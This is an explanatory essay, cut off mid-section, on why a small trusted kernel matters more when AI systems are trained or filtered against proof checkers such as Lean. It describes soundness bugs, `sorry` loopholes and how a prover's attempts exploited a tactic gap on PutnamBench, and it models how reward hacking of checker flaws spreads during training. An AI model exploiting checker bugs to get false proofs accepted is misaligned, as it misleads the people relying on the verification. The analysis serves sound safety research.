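# Why optimization pressure raises the value of a small trusted computing base in proof checking

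## What has to be trusted when a computer checks a proof?

A proof assistant lets people or other programs write mathematical proofs in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians use proof assistants for arguments too long to referee by hand, and engineers use them to prove properties of software. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-color theorem, the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing and Fermat's Last Theorem among the formally proved results. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Older ones include Isabelle and Rocq (called Coq until 2025).

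A proof assistant is a large program, and large programs have bugs. The usual reply is that most of these bugs do not matter, because only a small part of the system has to be right. The trusted computing base is all the code, rules and definitions that must be correct for an accepted proof to establish what it is said to establish. Designers have tried to keep it small since the first systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

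People used to write formal proofs, and now AI systems write them too. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026, as Hales recounts, Anthropic announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which its AI had generated 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so nearly all the confidence in such a proof has to come from the checker. Developers also train AI systems to produce whatever a checker accepts. To judge whether this makes a small trusted computing base more valuable than it was when people wrote the proofs, one has to know what the base contains.

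### One small theorem, from text to verdict

The following Lean theorem, adapted from the *Tactics* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, states that if p and q are true, then "p and q and p" is true.

```
theorem tiny (p q : Prop) (a : p) (b : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  · exact a
  · apply And.intro
    · exact b
    · exact a
```

The top line is the statement. In it, `p` and `q` are propositions, `a` is a proof of `p`, `b` is a proof of `q`, and the goal comes after the last colon. The lines below it are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The tactic `apply And.intro` splits an "and" goal into two goals, and `exact a` proves a goal by supplying `a`.

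Lean first parses this text into a syntax tree and expands any shorthand, as The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. Users can extend the parser in the middle of a file, so an earlier line could redefine ∧ to mean "or". A reader would still see `p ∧ q ∧ p`, but Lean would parse it as "p or q or p" and, given a suitable script, correctly accept a proof of that weaker claim. A mistake at this stage can change which statement Lean checks, but it cannot make the later stages accept a false one.

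Next comes elaboration, which translates the text into Lean's much simpler core language, fills in what the author left implicit and runs the tactics. The result is a proof term, the complete formal proof that goes to the final check. For `tiny` it is

```
fun p q a b => ⟨a, ⟨b, a⟩⟩
```

This is a function that takes the two propositions and their proofs and returns a pair whose first element is a and whose second element is the pair of b and a. A shorter script with different tactics yields the same term, and the final check depends only on the term.

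Suppose a buggy tactic produced ⟨a, ⟨a, a⟩⟩ instead. That term proves "p and p and p", which is not the goal, so Lean rejects it and the bug only wastes the user's time. A tactic's own code can break the rules of Lean's logic without making the proofs it produces unsound. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, gives the example of Aesop, a popular automation library. Its developers built part of it on a data type that Lean's logic forbids. The proofs Aesop finds are still fine, because each one is an ordinary proof term that Lean has to check.

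The front end consists of the parser, the elaborator, the tactics and the messages on the screen, and it is meant to be untrusted. The term a tactic produces needs no trust, but the tactic's side effects do. Tactics are programs and can do anything a program can, including calling low-level functions that add a theorem to Lean's records without any check.

The proof term then reaches the kernel, the part of a proof assistant that checks a finished proof step by step against the rules of the logic. Lean's kernel works out what the term proves and compares the result with the stated theorem. Since b proves q and a proves p, the inner pair proves "q and p". Since a proves p, the outer pair proves "p and (q and p)". This matches the stated theorem, so the kernel accepts the proof.

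A kernel may reject a valid proof or run forever on one. Lean's developers acknowledge that a specially crafted input can make their kernel run forever. Either failure leaves a valid proof uncertified, but doesn't certify anything false. The dangerous error is a soundness bug, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement.

One missing comparison in the kernel can make every statement provable. If a kernel did not check the middle component of our term, it would accept ⟨a, ⟨a, a⟩⟩ as a proof of "p and q and p". That proof does not use the assumption b, so the kernel would certify "p and q and p" from p alone, for any q. Taking p to be 0 = 0 and q to be 0 = 1 then gives a proof of 0 = 1. Because a false statement implies every statement, a soundness bug in an obscure part of the kernel can affect theorems that have nothing to do with that part.

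The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes one such bug. The kernel generated an auxiliary definition that left out certain parameters of a data type, so it did not type-check them. A submitter could put an ill-typed argument there and get the kernel to accept a proof of False, Lean's name for the statement that is never true.

Finally, whoever requested the check receives the verdict, as a pair of blue check marks in the editor or a build that ends without errors. The checking pipeline is the whole procedure that turns a submitted file into a verdict, including scripts, settings and the kernel. A false acceptance occurs when the pipeline reports success although the intended theorem has not been proved, whatever part failed. Any soundness bug can cause a false acceptance, but one can also occur when the kernel is flawless.

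### The layers around the kernel

Lean's kernel is a C++ program, so its results depend on a C++ compiler, Lean's runtime library (the code that manages memory and files for every Lean program), the operating system and the hardware. For speed, the kernel also uses a separate library for arithmetic on large numbers, which makes that library part of the trusted computing base.

These lower layers have bugs too. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, April 2026) describes using an AI agent to test a compression program that other agents had written and proved correct in Lean. The agent ran more than 105 million test inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime. The function that reserves memory for an array adds 24 bytes to the requested size, and for a request near the largest number the machine can represent,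 the sum wraps around to about 23. The program then reads far more data than the reserved memory can hold.

The overflow arose when a compiled program read a malformed file, and kirancodes did not turn it into a proof of a false theorem such as 0 = 1. But the kernel keeps its own records in memory. In the Rocq forum thread *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one contributor explains that tactics may contain any bug as long as they do not corrupt memory, but that Rocq users can corrupt it, after which there are no guarantees.

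Axioms form another layer. An axiom is a statement that the kernel takes without proof, and Lean lets anyone declare one. Lean's *Axioms* shows how little it takes to go wrong: declare False as an axiom, and a one-line proof of 2 = 5 follows. The kernel behaves correctly throughout, because it has checked that 2 = 5 follows from what the user assumed. Three axioms are standard in Lean and harmless. (One says that equivalent propositions are equal, one is a form of the axiom of choice, and one concerns quotients.)

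The axiom that matters most in practice is `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement and which authors don't deliberately declare. When an author writes `sorry` in place of an unfinished part of a proof, Lean's elaborator fills the gap with `sorryAx`. If `sorry` replaces the whole script of `tiny`, the kernel still accepts the theorem. Lean prints a warning for the theorem that contains the `sorry`, but a second theorem that only cites that theorem gets its blue check marks as usual.

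The remedy is the axiom report, which lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. The command `#print axioms`, followed by the theorem's name, produces it. For `tiny` the list is empty. If `sorryAx` appears, the proof of the theorem or of something it depends on is unfinished.

The report also shows when a proof has enlarged its trusted computing base. Some tactics do a calculation by running compiled code, which is much faster than having the kernel do it. The kernel then accepts the result through an axiom, without checking it. This adds Lean's whole compiler to the theorem's trusted computing base, so two theorems in the same file can have bases of very different sizes.

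The statement and every definition it mentions must also be trusted. A kernel can establish that a formal statement has a proof, but people must judge whether the statement expresses what its author had in mind. A misformalization, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal claim, passes every check described so far. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, calls this the most important remaining concern, especially when the subject is something in the real world. He complains that computer security researchers have often modeled a protocol in whatever dubious way gave them the result they wanted.

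The outermost layer is the script that reads the checker's output. One person proving one theorem hardly needs a script, but a company checking a million files overnight needs a program to build each file, read the output and record "proved" or "not proved". If that program checks for error messages but ignores warnings, it will record every file containing `sorry` as proved, even if the kernel is correct, because `sorry` produces only a warning.

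*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of The Lean Language Reference, separates honest submissions, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or mislead the reader. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class. For that class, Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes the theorem statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the submission inside a sandbox, exports the proof term, rechecks it outside the sandbox and confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested. Even then, the section lists a good deal more than a kernel that must be trusted: Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox, the absence of a bug common to all the checkers in use, and the human who wrote the statement.

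### Two ways to keep the base small

How did designers arrive at the idea of a kernel in the first place? There were two routes.

One goes back to N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system of 1968 was among the first proof checkers. De Bruijn observed that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, turned the observation into a standard. The proof itself may fill several megabytes, but a program that only tests whether each step obeys a small number of logical rules can be short enough for a logician to inspect. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it allows independent checking of its proofs by such a small program. Lean and Rocq both follow this design. A skeptic who distrusts Lean's developers can export the proof term of `tiny` and write a new checker for it. (The guide to type checking describes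 this as more than an afternoon's work but within reach of an amateur.)

Storing full proofs can take a lot of memory. Robin Milner ran into this problem in 1972 with a system called Stanford LCF, when full proofs filled the memory of a computer that could address little more than one megabyte. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs.

Without a stored proof, something else has to ensure that a theorem was actually proved. Milner's solution was to make "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. Only one small module can create values of that type, and it offers nothing except the axioms and the rules of inference. One of its functions might take a theorem A and a theorem B and return the theorem "A and B". To prove our example, a tactic would call this function on q and p, and then call it again on p and the result. The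 tactic never builds a proof term. But a buggy tactic still cannot fabricate a theorem, because the language's type checker rejects any program that tries to create one by other means. Isabelle and the HOL family of provers descend from this approach.

Both designs reduce the question of whether a huge system is correct to whether a small module is correct. Someone who doubts a result can run another checker on a stored proof, but in the LCF approach, as Paulson concedes, they have to trust the kernel because the system delivers no certificate to recheck. The LCF approach also relies more on the programming language's compiler, because its type checker stops code outside the kernel from creating theorems.

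Neither design guarantees that the small module is correct. A mistake in an inference rule can let an LCF system accept a false theorem, just as a missing comparison can in Lean's kernel. There is also steady pressure to enlarge the module. Barendregt and Wiedijk note that many systems let the checker verify certain equations by computing both sides. This saves enormous amounts of proof text, but they acknowledge that it makes de Bruijn's demand for a simple program somewhat harder to meet.

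Another family of tools has no small kernel. Dafny, and Verus for the language Rust, are auto-active verifiers, which means the programmer writes conditions into the code, such as "this function returns a sorted list", and the tool tries to prove them automatically. A translator turns the program and its conditions into logical formulas, and an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that would make a set of formulas true, looks for a counterexample. If the solver reports that none exists, the tool reports success. In ordinary use the tool doesn't produce a proof term that a second program could check. The user therefore has to trust both the translator, which might produce a formula weaker than the condition in the source, and the solver, usually Z3, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Dafny and Verus also let a programmer assume a condition without proving it, much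 like `sorry`.

### The verdict as a reward and as a filter

Everything so far applies to a human who wants to know whether a theorem is true. AI developers also use the checker's verdict for another purpose.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Proof checking fits this scheme very well. Give the model a statement x and let it write a file y. The pipeline returns V(x, y) = 1 if it accepts the file and 0 if it does not. In the simplest training method, each attempt changes the model's weights θ in proportion to

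V(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. An accepted file becomes more probable next time. A rejected one leaves the weights where they were.

Let T(x, y) = 1 if the file proves the intended theorem, and 0 otherwise. The developers care about T, but the formula does not include it, so training reinforces a false acceptance (V = 1 and T = 0) as strongly as a proof. Researchers use the term reward hacking when a model learns to score well in a way that its designers did not intend.

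Scoring proofs with a checker is still attractive because it is automatic, takes little compute, and is almost always right. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, worked on problems stated in Lean. Peterman, in *Creator of Lean*, an interview with de Moura, likens Lean's role in AlphaProof to the scaffolding of a game that an AI could play.

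A checker can also be used as a filter, without training the model. The developer samples a thousand candidate proofs of one statement, runs the pipeline on all of them and keeps whatever passes. Peterman describes leading laboratories doing this with large numbers of candidate proofs for unsolved problems. Each surviving file is still selected only because V = 1. This is probably harmless if the model can prove the theorem, since genuine proofs will far outnumber false acceptances. If the statement is false, it has no genuine proof, so any surviving file is a false acceptance.

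Optimization pressure means selecting outputs for the score they get, as in training on a score or sampling many outputs and keeping the best.

### The claim and its counterpoint

Suppose a process that selects files for acceptance by a checking pipeline replaces authors who want true theorems, while the pipeline's bugs stay the same. The claim under examination is that a larger share of the accepted files will then be false acceptances, and that removing any given bug from the trusted computing base will prevent more of them than it would have with human authors. If less trusted code also means fewer bugs, a small base is worth more under optimization pressure than without it.

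The last step concerns the amount of code, but a forgotten warning in a ten-line script can do as much damage as a flaw in the kernel. One could therefore accept that optimization pressure makes every bug more dangerous and still doubt that shrinking the kernel is the best response.

The claim about pressure is also open to objection, because training can only reinforce what the model has already done, and a filter can only keep what the model has written. Call the chance that one attempt from a given source sets off a given bug its trigger probability. If that probability stays at one in 10^15 while a training run makes a billion independent attempts, the chance of triggering the bug at least once is about one in a million. In all likelihood, the bug never earns a reward and the model never learns to exploit it.

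Many soundness bugs require very odd inputs. To reach the phantom-parameter bug in Lean's kernel, a submitter had to write a program that sent a malformed data type straight to the kernel, because the front end catches the bad argument in an ordinary definition. A model that writes only ordinary definitions and tactic scripts would not stumble on this bug, but one that is free to write any Lean program could, and its probability of triggering the bug may be much higher.

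## Why did soundness bugs rarely mislead human users?

Proof assistants had soundness bugs long before anyone trained an AI system against them, and Rocq's record is the best documented. According to Sozeau's *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021), somebody reports at least once a year that Rocq has accepted a proof of False. Sozeau attributes these failures to programming errors and unforeseen interactions between parts of the system, rather than to the logic, whose rules had led to no contradiction in 30 years except when someone added a new axiom. By 2021 Rocq's kernel had about 20,000 lines of OCaml and another 10,000 lines of C, which was enough code for both kinds of problem to occur.

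Rocq's developers keep a public list of soundness bugs, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*. The version for release 8.20 has about 55 entries from some two decades, though these include faults in Rocq's separate checker, in its axiom reports and in the axioms of its libraries. Most of the people who found the bugs are Rocq developers, and one of them, Gaëtan Gilbert, found 13, alone or with others. The typical discoverer was someone who knew the code well, rather than a mathematician whose theorem had turned out to be false.

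Soundness bugs were more common in some systems than in others. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concedes that Isabelle has had more of them than HOL Light and HOL4, two related provers in the LCF tradition, but still only a few. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large algebra collaboration that used Lean, describes Lean's soundness bugs as "rare but not entirely non-existent". PVS, a prover from the research institute SRI with automatic decision procedures inside its kernel, was much less reliable. Griffioen and Huisman, in *A Comparison of PVS and Isabelle/HOL*, report that new bugs appeared frequently in the 1990s and that some of them led to proofs of true = false.

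Isabelle also had a recent failure outside its kernel. Its build command should reject any file that contains `sorry`, but in the December 2025 release it accepted them. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traced the fault to a confusion of options that made the command treat a batch build like an interactive session. The developers replaced the release in January. An author who has typed `sorry` usually knows that the proof is unfinished, even if the build succeeds.

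### The search for a victim

Despite the many soundness bugs in proof checkers, there are hardly any recorded cases of one misleading a user. In a 2016 exchange on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, Paulson wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had published a machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. Carneiro (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, replied that in a trivial sense people do this regularly, because the usual way to demonstrate a soundness bug is to prove a contradiction. But Carneiro did not know of any major result that a bug had subtly spoiled.

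Griffioen and Huisman expected PVS to go on having soundness bugs but still recommended it, partly because users had hardly ever run into the earlier ones by accident. They knew of "only a single case", which neither they nor anyone else has described. It is the closest thing to an example of a soundness bug misleading an honest user.

There could be false theorems that nobody has noticed, but the evidence against them is more than a lack of complaints, because people rerun old proofs whenever they upgrade. If the developers have fixed a bug, a proof that depended on it will usually stop checking, and its author will find out. Separate checkers sometimes provide the same kind of test. Enrico Tassi found one Rocq bug by running such a checker on the Mathematical Components library, a large body of formalized algebra. Rocq had failed to save some of the constraints that keep its logic consistent.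 The developers judged that a user could have exploited this bug by mistake, but their entry on the bug does not mention any false theorem in the library.

### Why people kept missing the bugs

People mostly formalize arguments they already believe. The Kepler conjecture had a conventional proof before its formalization began. If a kernel bug had let a bad step through, the formal proof would have had a gap, but the theorem would probably still have been true. To end up with a false theorem, an author has to hit a bug while trying to prove something false. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the statements people try to prove is false, and that one proof in a million sets off a soundness bug by accident. If the two are independent, a bug yields a false theorem about once in a billion proofs. (They are not quite independent, since an author with a false statement will keep trying variations until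 something works or patience runs out.)

In software verification, a soundness bug must meet further conditions to mislead anyone. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, consider what it would take for a Rocq bug to invalidate that proof. They assume that CompCert's designers would not exploit a bug on purpose, so the designers would have to trigger one by mistake, in code that looks innocent to anyone who inspects it. The bug would also have to hide a compiler error that shows up only in very specific cases, since ordinary testing would reveal any other. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this highly unlikely, which seems right, but their argument depends on the designers acting in good faith.

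Human authors also write in familiar patterns, and many of the bugs arise only from very unusual input. In one version of Rocq, an optional component that compiles definitions for speed translated the names `α` and `__U03b1_` into the same internal name. Someone who defined the first as True and the second as False could make the system confuse the two, but few people would ever name anything `__U03b1_`. Another bug needed a data type with more than 256 constructors (the alternative forms its values can take). Rocq's virtual machine could then mistake one constructor for another, which was enough to prove False. Monniaux and Boulmé note that this bug was so ludicrous that it ended up on a satirical website.

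Rocq's developers often record how likely a user is to hit a soundness bug by accident. They give several bugs ratings such as "unlikely to be activated by chance", and some bugs require a custom plugin or a hand-crafted compiled file. They consider others easier to hit. For example, Rocq sorts its types into levels to prevent paradoxes, but for one class of definitions it failed to record all the constraints between levels. The developers rated the risk from this bug as moderate. It dates from May 2006, and they fixed it in August 2019.

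When users do hit a bug, they tend to notice. Someone who has struggled with a lemma for a week will be suspicious if it closes in one line. Soundness bugs are especially easy to notice once they yield a proof of False, because then every goal closes, including ones the user knows are wrong. Paulson observed in the 2016 exchange that users had generally recognized the errors in their provers.

Finally, an honest user has nothing to gain when a prover accepts an invalid proof. A mathematician who wants to know whether a lemma holds is worse off with a wrong answer, and an engineer who ships a flawed compiler will get complaints from customers. This reason is the least reliable, because it depends entirely on who is using the prover.

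Schmalz, who was writing a thesis, asked the Isabelle mailing list whether stronger soundness guarantees than Isabelle's make any practical difference. Paulson replied that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, although he had seen unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties spoil many. Mark Adams, the author of a small prover called HOL Zero, did not dispute this. But in 2012 he expected companies to start outsourcing proofs to contractors, and he thought commercial pressure would tempt some contractors to exploit soundness bugs deliberately. He compared the complacency about provers to the way people in the 1970s and 1980s dismissed the risk that users would exploit security holes. He was already offering $100 for each new soundness-related vulnerability in HOL Zero.

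### A failure rate belongs to a program and its users

Mark Adams's warning is an instance of a general principle in software reliability: an estimate of how often a program will fail holds only while the program receives the same inputs with the same relative frequencies. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call these inputs and their frequencies the program's operational profile. They make the estimate by choosing test cases in proportion to the frequencies.

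For a proof checker, let P(x) be the probability that a submission from human users is the file x, and let F be the set of files that cause a false acceptance. The failure rate under human use is

f(P) = Σ P(x), summed over all x in F.

The set F depends on the checker and on what the submitter was asked to prove, while P depends on who is submitting. If another source submits files with probabilities Q(x), the failure rate becomes f(Q) even if the checker hasn't changed, so Lean's kernel has no single failure rate.

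How much does a clean record under P tell us about Q? Suppose people had submitted a million independent proofs without a single false acceptance. By a standard statistical rule, we could be 95% confident that f(P) is below about three in a million. To carry this over to the new source, we need the largest value of Q(x)/P(x) among the files in F. Call it r. Then

f(Q) ≤ r · f(P).

If the new source writes some of the dangerous files 100,000 times as often as people do, r is 100,000 and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from three in a million to 30%. If people never write those files, r has no finite value and the clean record gives no limit. Because r is smaller for a model that closely imitates human proofs, the record is much more informative about such a model than about a process that searches for whatever the checker accepts.

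Reliability engineers have known about this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, remark that operating systems are notoriously more reliable at some sites than at others. They add that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) applies the principle to language models, whose behavior can change when a user merely rewords a task.

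Safety engineers call an appeal to past service a proven-in-use argument. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that companies need such arguments to move an existing product into a new environment. For the two highest safety levels, the European standard they discuss recommends a million hours of operation (only about 114 years) and at least two years of experience with different equipment.

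### What heavy use removes, and what it leaves behind

Edward Adams at IBM showed in 1984 that 114 years of running time can reveal little about software's faults. His study is unusually informative because most data on software faults include no measure of use, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*. IBM had one because it charged customers by machine usage, so Adams could estimate how often each fault caused trouble per year of running time.

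Littlewood and Strigini report that, in one study of large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A customer who ran one machine continuously for ten years had roughly a 0.2% chance of meeting any given fault of this kind. Over a million hours of operation, the chance would still be only about 2%.

Adams studied whether IBM should install fixes before customers ran into the faults. He concluded that most of the benefit came from removing a small number of frequent faults early. A fix can introduce new errors, so for a typical customer it was often better to leave a rare fault alone. This is sensible advice for a fixed population of users, but it also means that a mature program may contain many faults that its owners have good reason not to look for.

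The old record offers some reassurance even against a search process, because heavy use removes the bugs that are easiest to hit. For example, Rocq versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 gave wrong results for any computation with the big-number library on 32-bit machines, and the developers fixed the fault within a few releases. The bug in Rocq's levels, which takes more unusual definitions to trigger, lasted 13 years. Mark Adams thought in 2012 that the kernels of the HOL family were probably quite safe by then because people used them so much.

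But users find bugs only in the parts of a program they use. Rocq's optional native compiler compared the wrong components when checking whether two function types were equal. The developers rated the risk as "systematic", yet the bug remained from version 8.5 to 8.16.0. It affected only installations with native computation enabled.

The returns from finding and fixing faults also diminish quickly. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a military-style command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause failures most often show up and get fixed first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability less.

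The bugs that remain after decades of human use tend to be ones that people seldom trigger. Some may be just as hard for a search process to trigger, but others may be hard to trigger only for people, like the bug that required someone to name a definition `__U03b1_`.

Human users also normally report a proof of False when they stumble on one, and the developers repair the kernel. During a training run, a soundness bug stays in place unless somebody inspects the accepted proofs.

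## How does searching for accepted proofs change the odds of hitting a bug?

The bound f(Q) ≤ r · f(P) allows a new source of proofs to fail far more often than people do. Whether it will depends on how it selects its files. A mathematician submits a proof because it looks right, whereas a developer who samples from a model, or trains one, keeps a file because the pipeline accepted it.

Economists know this danger as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for a high score on it. Here the measure is the verdict V, which should track T, whether the file proves the intended theorem. On Lean's public forum, Rute (2025) gave a two-line file that redefines addition as multiplication and then "proves" 1 + 0 = 0, and warned that AI trained by reinforcement learning could find such exploits and learn to use them repeatedly. In *Can You Hear the Shape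 of a Lean Soundness Bug?*, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof of a significant result will get past comparator and then survive 48 hours of expert attention. Max thinks one will and Thomas disagrees, but both expect some model to cheat.

We can't tell from Goodhart's law how fast a measure becomes unreliable, or whether a very good one becomes unreliable at all. To work that out, we need some arithmetic about filtering, repeated sampling, training and the amount of trusted code. The input numbers below are illustrative, not measured, and some of the assumptions are doubtful.

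### What a filter keeps

Suppose a model makes one attempt at a theorem. With probability v the attempt is a valid proof, and with probability b it is a false acceptance. Otherwise the pipeline rejects it. A filter throws the rejected attempts away, so the false share of what remains is

b / (v + b).

With the same checker and the same bug, the share of accepted files that are false depends on v. Let b be one in ten million. If the theorem is easy for the model, with v = 0.3, about one accepted file in three million is false. If the theorem is so hard that v is also one in ten million, half of the accepted files are false. If the statement is false, v = 0 and every accepted file is false.

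A proof checker with a rare bug is very safe on easy theorems but useless on false statements. People mostly formalize results they already have an argument for, which keeps v high. A lab that runs its model on unsolved problems lacks this protection, because some of the conjectures will be false and others will be too hard for the model to prove.

The calculation assumes that b stays the same as theorems get harder, which is doubtful because b could rise or fall. A model that can't find a valid proof may write more unusual files, which would raise b just as v falls. But it may also be unable to write the context that an exploit needs, which would lower b.

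Programming offers some evidence on the formula. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew at least 200 programs per task from most of their models on one benchmark and 50 on another. They filtered the programs with each benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked those that passed with a much larger set of tests. Weaker models, which have a lower v, had a higher false share among their accepted programs. Drawing more samples does not change that share.

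Stroebl and colleagues also asked how long one should keep trying if a wrong program carries a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when computation was free. This is because tasks still unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, and the next program accepted for a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

A high share of the proofs that a Lean checking pipeline accepts can be false, even though proof checkers have been classed as oracles that never accept a wrong answer. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) tested the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of 659 university competition problems. Their pipeline accepted a file if it compiled and a scan found no `sorry`. In the version of Lean they used, the `apply?` tactic could leave a gap in a proof without triggering the usual warning, so they ran the axiom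 report on every accepted proof and threw out those that depended on `sorryAx`. With 32 attempts per problem, the pipeline had accepted proofs of 13 problems, and 4 of them were false acceptances.

On miniF2F, an easier benchmark, the same model solved about three quarters of the problems and the audit found no false acceptances. The formula predicts this pattern, but b may also have been lower on miniF2F, since the known exploit relied on particular lemmas about infinite sets. The same audit found no false acceptances for two other provers on any benchmark.

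### What more attempts add

In N independent attempts, the chance of at least one false acceptance is

1 − (1 − b)^N.

If b is one in ten million, a thousand attempts have about a one in 10,000 chance of producing a false acceptance. Ten million attempts have a 63% chance, and a hundred million are almost certain to produce one.

How much this matters depends on when the search stops. If a developer stops at the first accepted file, the easy theorem takes three or four attempts, and the chance that the file is false remains one in three million, however large the budget. On a false statement, the search continues until it hits the bug or the money runs out. Large values of N therefore occur on the statements for which v is small.

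Vamshi and Yang found that going from 32 to 128 attempts per problem raised the number of genuinely solved PutnamBench problems from 9 to 10, while false acceptances rose from 4 to 8. When they used a tree search that relies on the checker's verdicts to decide where to look next, genuine solutions went from 16 to 25 and false acceptances from 11 to 19. Each figure comes from a single run, and Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the higher counts to the tree search. But the figures do show that more than 40% of acceptances can be false in practice when the problems are hard and the pipeline has a reachable flaw.

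The formula also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. A given error is more likely on some problems than on others. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight attempts at the same problem. (GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a popular training method that compares several attempts at one problem.) *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of imperfect verifiers by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports that the study found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. The review adds that shared difficulty may explain part of this correlation. The verifier checked final answers rather than proofs.

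Correlation gives some protection to a search devoted to one theorem, but little to a training run that works through a large problem set. As an extreme example, suppose that b is one in 10,000 on one problem out of a thousand and zero on the rest, so that the average is still one in ten million. Ten million attempts at one randomly chosen problem now have only a 0.1% chance of a false acceptance, instead of 63%. But if the developer spreads the same attempts evenly over all thousand problems, the chance is back at 63%.

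### How training multiplies a rare trick

A filter leaves the model as it was. Training changes it, and in particular it can change b.

Let s be the share of attempts that use some trick. In the simplest account, each update multiplies the odds s/(1 − s) by e^(ηΔ), where the step size η sets how strongly the model reacts to reward, and Δ is the trick's average reward minus the average reward of all other attempts. If the trick always works and honest attempts succeed 30% of the time, Δ is 0.7. With η = 0.1, each update multiplies the odds by about 1.07. A trick that starts in one attempt in a million then reaches half of all attempts after ln(1,000,000)/0.07, or about 200 updates.

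Exploiting a soundness bug earns much more reward than writing valid proofs because the same exploit works on many problems. A bug that yields a proof of False can be used to close every goal, while an argument about prime numbers helps with one theorem and perhaps a few related ones. In a batch of a hundred different problems, the exploit can earn a reward on all of them.

Three assumptions in this account are questionable. The trick may not work everywhere, and honest success may not stay at 30%, since the training is meant to raise it. If it reached 90%, the gap would shrink to 0.1 and parity would take about 1,400 updates. The most doubtful assumption is that an update multiplies the odds by the same factor however rare the trick is. A model learns only from the attempts it makes, so a trick that appears in one attempt in a million is rewarded only that often.

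Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for GRPO that takes this into account. GRPO gives each attempt the score

A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation),

and pushes the model toward attempts with high scores. If s is the share of attempts that use the trick, and the pipeline accepts nothing else on that problem, their equation becomes

ds/dt = η · s^(3/2) · (1 − s)^(3/2),

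where t counts updates. At the same step size of 0.1, going from one in a million to parity now takes 20,000 updates rather than 200.

It takes much longer still if honest attempts sometimes succeed. In a group of eight, a lone passing attempt gets a score of about 2.6, but if half the group passes, each success gets 1. The table applies several rules to two starting points. The last row uses the basic rule from the first section, in which an accepted file pushes the weights by ∇ log π, and assumes that a single adjustable number controls whether the model uses the trick.

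| Rule for the trick's growth | Updates to parity from 1 in 100 | Updates to parity from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each update multiplies the odds by the same factor | 66 | 200 |
| GRPO, honest attempts never succeed | 200 | 20,000 |
| GRPO, honest attempts succeed 30% of the time | 700 | 6.5 million |
| Basic rule, honest attempts succeed 30% of the time | 1,500 | 14 million |

Step sizes are not quite comparable across rows, so the pattern matters more than the exact ratios. Under any of these rules, an exploit that already appears in one attempt in a hundred can become dominant within an ordinary training run. One that appears in one attempt in a million can do so only under the first rule, or in a very long run on problems that the model cannot solve legitimately. The figure of 200 updates is therefore a low estimate of how long an exploit would take to become dominant.

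Even these equations describe only average behavior, so they leave out luck. With 256 attempts per update, a trick that has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt first appears after about 4,000 updates on average, and training cannot reinforce it until then. If that chance is exactly zero, training can never raise it.

A real model, however, uses the same weights for many behaviors, so rewarding one behavior can make a similar one more likely before the model has tried it. None of the rules in the table allow for this, because they keep a separate number for each trick.

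### Errors that a model can repeat

The main result in *Rate or Fate?* seems to remove the worry about verifier bugs. Rad and colleagues predict that training still reaches full accuracy, only more slowly, as long as the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while corrupting its rewards, and learning broke down where the theory predicted. Lean's kernel meets the theory's condition by an enormous margin.

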